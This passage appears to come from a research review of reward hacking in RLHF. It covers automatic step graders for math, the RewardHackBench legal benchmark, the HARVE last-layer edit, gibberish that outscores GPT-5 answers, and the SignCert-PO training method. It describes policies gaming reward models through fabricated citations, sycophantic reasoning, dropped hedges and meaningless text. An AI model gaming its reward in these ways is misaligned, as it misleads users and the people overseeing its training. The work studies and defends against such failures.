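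A program decides whether a step is wrong. According to the summary of the work for the ICML 2026 conference, neither a person nor a large AI judge is involved. The program first requires the new step to be similar to the reference step, then compares the two algebraically and numerically and looks for errors such as division by zero or inconsistent units. Its labels are therefore better founded than an assumption, but a valid step that computes something different from the reference could still count as wrong. (As printed, the rule calls a step incorrect only if every test finds a fault. Few mistakes would do that, so the actual program probably requires less.)

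The researchers used the grader to guide four language models, which could try each step up to five times. The table shows the change in the percentage of problems solved compared with ReST-MCTS, which trains the grader on solutions from a tree search.

| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| JEEBench | +1.2 | +4.7 | +4.1 | +2.4 |
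| OlympiadBench | +5.1 | +5.7 | +6.4 | +3.7 |
| AIME25 | +3.5 | +2.3 | +1.3 | +3.1 |
| AMC | +3.3 | +2.0 | −0.4 | +1.4 |

The average gain is 2.3 points when all results are weighted equally. The paper reports 3.4, but some of its printed averages don't match the individual results. There was no gain on MATH500, whose problems resemble the training problems, and the largest gains were on OlympiadBench. This pattern is encouraging for transfer to problems unlike those used in training.

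Juneja and colleagues also adapted Adv-RM to grade steps, using disagreement between two graders instead of the automatic checks. With Gemma 3 27B as the solver, this version averaged 59.9% over the five benchmarks, compared with 81.8% for their own method. Checked labels may explain part of the difference, but the two methods also used different training data, and only Juneja and colleagues' own method trained the generator and the grader together.

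Gemma 3 12B reached 86.8% accuracy on MATH500 when trained with the new grader as a reward, compared with 83.0% with the ReST-MCTS grader and 80.0% with a reward based only on the final answer. In this experiment, the policy also earned reward for correct final answers, which makes it much harder to gain reward by fooling the grader. The result therefore doesn't show whether the grader would withstand the kind of training that Tiwari and colleagues used.

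The new grader agreed with human labels more often than the other methods did on part of PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual steps as right or wrong. This comparison measures agreement about correctness, not about which response people prefer.

Even correctness can be hard to label. The researchers found that their grader often accepts theorems used outside their conditions. In one of their examples, the solver applies a convergence test for alternating series to

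$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{(-1)^{\lfloor\sqrt n\rfloor}}{\sqrt n},$$

whose terms don't alternate one by one. The paper comments that the series converges conditionally. It actually diverges, because each run of terms with the same sign adds up to about 2, so the partial sums keep jumping up and down.

### Correct answers and preferred answers

A reward model that judges correctness better may not predict preferences better, because correctness often doesn't decide between two responses. Suppose exactly one response is correct in 40% of pairs, and people choose it 75% of the time. In the other 60%, both responses are right, both are wrong or the question has no right answer. If the model learns to identify the correct response in 95% of the first group instead of 80%, its agreement with people on those pairs rises from 65% to 72.5%, assuming its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. Overall agreement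 rises by 3 points if nothing else changes, but a 5-point loss on the other 60% of pairs would cancel that gain.

People also sometimes choose the incorrect response. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers still often preferred responses with web links that didn't work. A reward model trained to reject such links would therefore agree with the workers less often.

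Standards of correctness can also be stricter than people want. One problem that Juneja and colleagues discuss is to find the value of $(x^5-1)/(x-1)$ at $x=1$. The solver cancels the common factor and gets 5, the expected answer. Their grader flags the cancellation because it divides by zero at that point, while the ReST-MCTS grader accepts it. The objection is sound, but a student who wanted the limit might well prefer the short solution.

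## Failures that leading reward models still miss

Adversarial training repairs kinds of failure that researchers already know about, so its value depends partly on how many they have yet to find. *HARVE* (S. Liu, Bo, et al., 2026) tested eight open reward models on 13 kinds of failure. Every model preferred the worse response more than 30% of the time on at least one kind.

### Sound and hacked answers

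RewardHackBench, released in June 2026, contains 1,203 pairs, of which 784 each match a sound answer to a legal question with a flawed one. Two New York attorneys wrote or revised these questions and the sound answers, working from examples by language models and from existing legal benchmarks. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each sound answer to add one flaw while keeping its length and structure. One question is about a tenant with unreliable heating who has withheld rent and faces eviction. The flawed answer gives much the same advice as the sound one but adds fabricated or unsupported legal citations.

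Three law students, supervised by attorneys, checked that the sound answers were correct and that each hacked answer had its intended flaw and no obvious others. The hacked answers are only about 1% longer on average than the sound ones. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, through RewardBench's Chat-Hard section.

The students knew which answer was meant to be better, so the legal pairs reflect an expert standard rather than the choices of people who ask such questions. The table shows how often the reward models preferred the sound response on the 967 test pairs. The averages weight each model equally.

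| Flaw in the worse response | Test pairs | Lowest model | Average | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up sources | 62 | 34% | 77% | 98% |
| Legal jargon without substance | 69 | 61% | 78% | 87% |
| Extra citations that give no support | 67 | 46% | 71% | 96% |
| Part of a legal test left out | 70 | 46% | 62% | 79% |
| Burden of proof reversed | 70 | 87% | 97% | 100% |
| Reasoning bent towards the user's wishes | 70 | 51% | 84% | 99% |
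| Disclaimers in place of an answer | 70 | 64% | 87% | 99% |
| Hedges removed | 70 | 21% | 60% | 77% |
| Answer to a similar prompt | 134 | 45% | 67% | 90% |
| Answer to an altered instruction | 92 | 43% | 68% | 96% |
| Confident factual errors | 47 | 62% | 72% | 81% |
| Naturally occurring errors | 100 | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Hand-made distractors | 46 | 43% | 66% | 87% |

The eight models scored the sound response higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of all pairs. Five of them fell below 50% in at least one category, for a total of ten such results. Most of these ten could be due to chance, since a result based on 70 pairs has a standard error of about 6 points and only two are more than two standard errors below 50%.

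The models also had different weaknesses. The smallest Skywork model preferred made-up sources two times out of three, while both InternLM2 models rejected them more than 90% of the time. Among the legal categories, the smaller InternLM2 model did worst on answers that left out part of a legal test. A developer therefore can't assume that adversarial pairs collected for one reward model will cover the failures of another. Size didn't reliably predict overall scores either, as the largest model, with 20 billion parameters, scored 79.9% and one with 3 billion scored 82.8%.

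### Answers without their hedges

Reward models had their lowest average accuracy on pairs that tested for missing hedges. For each pair, GPT-5-mini rewrote a sound answer to remove words such as "likely" and "generally" and present its conclusions as certain. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, a reward model with 3 billion parameters, scored the sound answer higher in only 15 of 70 pairs (21%), and the best model did so in 77%.

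This weakness also appears outside law and in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on questions with known answers, including the model that led RewardBench 2 at the time. When the correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer expressed with doubt.

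The models may have learned from human raters to prefer overconfident answers. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that raters in preference datasets give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty. A reward model that prefers the overconfident answer may therefore be predicting its labelers' preferences correctly, and correcting it to match the attorneys' standard more closely could make it agree less with ordinary raters.

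### Editing the final scoring layer

Liu and colleagues also proposed a repair, called HARVE, that changes only the last layer of a reward model. The rest of the model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers $h(x,y)$, and the last layer multiplies each by a weight and adds the results:

$$r(x,y)=w\cdot h(x,y).$$

For each reward model, the researchers pick the three or four legal categories where it does worst on the training pairs. In each category, they take the pairs that fooled the model and average the difference between $h$ for the hacked response and $h$ for the sound one. This gives a direction in which hacked responses tend to differ. They then calculate the part of $w$ that lies along these directions, $Pw$, and subtract it:

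$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha P w.$$

Suppose there are two features, the weights are $(2,1)$ and the only hacking direction is $(1,0)$. With $\alpha=1$, the new weights are $(0,1)$ and the first feature no longer affects the reward. With $\alpha=1.25$, they are $(-0.5,1)$, so the model penalizes the feature it used to reward.

The edit needs very little data. The researchers estimated each direction from 3 to 20 pairs, about nine on average. They report that these directions match the scoring weights better than directions estimated from all the training pairs, and take this as a sign that the pairs that fooled the model isolate what it rewards. But selecting pairs in which the hacked response scored higher almost guarantees a better match.

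For comparison, each reward model was fine-tuned on all 157 legal training pairs mixed with ordinary preference pairs, in ratios of 3:1 and 5:1. The table averages the results for the eight models. In the hard pairs of RM-Bench, a separate benchmark, style favors the wrong response.

| Test | Original | Fine-tuned, 5:1 | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories used to build the edit | 62.3% | 69.6% | 86.2% |
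| All other categories | 79.9% | 82.1% | 80.9% |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 56.4% | 57.0% | 61.7% |

The HARVE edit raised accuracy on held-out pairs by 24 points in the categories used to build it and by 1 point in the others. It therefore repairs known failures effectively but transfers weakly to other kinds. The paper's text gives the first gain as 21.1 points and says that the other categories improved for every model, but its results show small losses there for three models.

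The chosen values of $\alpha$ ranged from 1.1 to 2.5, so every edit reversed a preference instead of just removing it. At 2.5, a change that used to add 1 point to the score now subtracts 1.5. RewardHackBench mostly can't detect this overcorrection, because in its pairs the response with the suspect feature is always the worse one. The pairs in which one response gives disclaimers instead of an answer partly test whether an edited model scores caution too highly, but the main results after editing combine them with the other sycophancy pairs.

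### What the edit does to ordinary accuracy

The RM-Bench results don't settle whether the edit harms ordinary judgments. Liu and colleagues used the benchmark when choosing $\alpha$, and nearly half of the total gain comes from one model, RM-Mistral, which rose from 44.4% to 65.1%. They also report scores only for the hard pairs. A model that learned to penalize polished writing would do better on those and worse on the easy pairs, where the right response is the more polished one. Scores on the two sets can differ widely. Lamparth and colleagues point out that the top reward model on RM-Bench scored 89.0% on easy pairs and 46.6% on hard ones.

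*One Bias After Another* provides better evidence about ordinary accuracy because it tested a similar edit on all of RewardBench 2. The edit removes a direction from $h$ instead of from $w$, which for a linear last layer produces the same scores as HARVE with $\alpha=1$. Removing a length direction lowered average accuracy over five models from 70.1% to 69.3%, and removing an uncertainty direction left it at 70.1%. A mild edit therefore seems to have little effect on ordinary accuracy. Neither study tested its edited models on human choices between ordinary responses.

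In the same study, researchers tested reward models on questions they could answer correctly, but had the user suggest a wrong answer. The models agreed with the user 24% to 63% of the time. Editing the models to remove a direction for agreement could not reduce this without also making them less likely to agree when the user was right, or causing other losses. HARVE's results don't contradict this, because only two of its eight edits targeted reasoning distorted to suit the user's wishes.

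An older reward model favored long answers. But several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, were less accurate when the correct answer to a mathematics problem was long. Adding more training pairs that penalize padding could make these newer models worse.

### The adversarially trained models in the comparison

Nearly all of these results describe ordinary reward models. The exceptions are the 16 fine-tuned versions in the HARVE study, two for each of the eight models, which were trained on hacked responses labelled as worse. These versions are adversarially trained in the sense used here, although they serve only as a baseline in the study.

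The 5:1 versions gained 7 points on the categories that HARVE targeted and 2 points on the others, where all eight models improved. Some of the 2-point gain is not transfer, because the fine-tuning data covered every legal category. The LLMBar pairs are a cleaner test of transfer because no one used them for training or editing.

| LLMBar pairs | Original | Fine-tuned, 5:1 | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
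| Off-topic answers | 66.8% | 69.5% | 72.5% |
| Polished answers with errors | 79.8% | 81.0% | 78.7% |

Fine-tuning on legal failures helped a little with both kinds of general failure, while the edit helped more with one and slightly hurt the other. The gains from fine-tuning were uneven across models, with RM-Mistral accounting for nearly half of the gain on off-topic answers. The study can't show that the hacked pairs alone caused these gains, because fine-tuning also used five times as many ordinary pairs, and the study didn't test models fine-tuned only on ordinary pairs.

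This was also light adversarial training. The researchers kept the last layer fixed, used one low learning rate for every model and trained on 157 hacked pairs, but they tuned HARVE's strength separately for each model. Stronger training might have closed some of the gap. Still, the results suggest that training on a small set of adversarial pairs leaves most failures in place, even failures of the same kind. Tamber and colleagues also found uneven transfer when they trained against different kinds of text edit.

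### Why passing a fixed test isn't enough

Even if a reward model passed all 13 categories, a policy trained with it could still learn some other way to gain reward. In Lamparth and colleagues' length-penalty experiment, for example, accuracy fell on open questions but not on multiple-choice ones. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the correction a success.

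They also prove more generally that no score calculated on a fixed set of responses can always distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that goes too far or shifts the bias to another feature, even if the score uses the true quality of every response. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set the same and changes only the policy's starting point, which affects the outcome of training but not the test score.

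Fixed tests are still useful despite the theorem. If a reward model prefers made-up sources on RewardHackBench, it has a fault that a policy might exploit. But passing the test doesn't prove that a fault has been fixed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-n selection or a short run of reinforcement learning, with at least two different starting policies. Researchers should then measure correctness along with length, confidence and sycophancy. Liu and colleagues did not train any policies with their edited models.

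### High scores for meaningless text

RewardHackBench contains only readable responses, so it can't detect when reward models give gibberish high scores, a failure that Zhang and colleagues reported in April 2026. They tested two 8-billion-parameter reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. An automatic search guided only by the models' scores found gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the version of the search.

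The models scored random text far below GPT-5's answers and ranked it above them at most 1% of the time. High-scoring gibberish is therefore rare, and adding random text to the training data would mostly give the model examples that it already scores low.

The same problem limits training on readable failures. Adv-RM's attacker and people who write adversarial examples by hand both produce natural language, so neither would normally come across the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found. They suggest adversarial training on this gibberish but did not try it, and they tested no adversarially trained reward model. Such training would at least avoid wrong labels and should barely affect agreement on ordinary pairs. It is unknown whether a new search would find other gibberish afterwards.

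In policy training, the penalty for drifting from the starting policy offers some protection. Without such a penalty, the best version of the search scored about 26 points above GPT-5's answers on the top-ranked reward model. With $\beta=0.01$, the penalty would cancel a 26-point gain on a 2,000-token response once training had made each token, on average, 3.7 times as likely. A policy that normally writes fluent text would have to make meaningless tokens far more likely than that.

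The penalty does much less to stop a policy from dropping its hedges. If a policy removes three hedges from an answer, each time making the new wording ten times as likely as before, the penalty is only $0.01\times 3\times\ln 10$, or 0.07 points. Readable failures close to ordinary text may therefore matter more in RLHF than gibberish, even though the gibberish scores are more striking.

### Making policy training more cautious

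Adversarial training is meant to reduce reward hacking by improving the reward model, and Tamber and colleagues found that policies trained with such models drifted less. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, also April 2026) presents SignCert-PO, a method that leaves the reward model as it is and changes how the policy learns from it.

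In this kind of training, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, usually eight. The advantage $A_j$ of response $j$ is its reward model score minus the group's average. The policy becomes more likely to write responses with a positive advantage and less likely to write those with a negative one. If an error in the reward model turns a negative advantage positive, the policy learns to repeat a response it should avoid.

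SignCert-PO calculates how small a change to the last layer's weights would reverse the sign:

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert},$$

where $h_j$ is the response's list of features and $\bar h$ is the group's average. The method then multiplies the advantage by $1-\varepsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\varepsilon$ sets the level of caution. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and two responses both have an advantage of 1. If the first is at a distance of 2 from the average features, $\Delta$ is 0.5 and its advantage shrinks to 0.8. If the second is at a distance of 20, $\Delta$ is 0.05 and its advantage becomes −1. The policy then learns to avoid the second response, although the reward model scored it just as far above average.

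This is a strong form of caution. The researchers set $\varepsilon$ to reverse the advantage of 10% to 50% of the responses in each batch, choosing the exact share for each experiment.

The table shows how often each resulting policy's responses beat human-written or reference responses, as judged by a larger model instead of humans. The last column gives the best result from three earlier methods, one of which uses an ensemble of reward models.

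| Task and policy | Before training | Ordinary training | SignCert-PO | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% | 47.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% | 78.3% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% | 69.1% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% | 90.0% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% | 38.3% |
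| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% | 48.6% |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings, though some of its leads are within the variation between runs. On the instruction tasks, ordinary training left both policies worse than before it, and SignCert-PO prevented this.

The largest gain, on summaries with Pythia 1B, depends heavily on when training stops. Ordinary training peaked at 55.8% before falling to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%. A developer who could recognize the best point and stop there would therefore gain about 6 points from SignCert-PO instead of 39. SignCert-PO still needed the drift penalty, since quality collapsed under both methods when the penalty's weight, $\beta$, was only 0.001.

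In the Pythia 1B experiment, the reward model's agreement with the larger model on the policy's responses fell towards 50% during ordinary training but stayed around 60% with SignCert-PO. The reward model was the same in both cases. Agreement was higher with SignCert-PO because the policy kept writing responses that the reward model could judge. Higher agreement on a policy's responses may therefore come from a change in the policy rather than a better reward model.

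Ono and colleagues also combined SignCert-PO with a method that retrains the reward model as the policy changes. In one run each, retraining alone reached 57.6% on the Pythia 1B summaries and the combination reached 62.3%. The retraining is meant to keep the reward model accurate on the policy's new responses and doesn't search for failures, so this isn't a test of adversarial training.

SignCert-PO can't correct an error that the reward model makes consistently, because $\Delta_j$ measures how easily the advantage's sign would change, not whether that sign is correct. If a reward model reliably scores overconfident answers well above hedged ones, the advantage has the wrong sign and that sign would not easily change, so the policy learns from it almost as usual.
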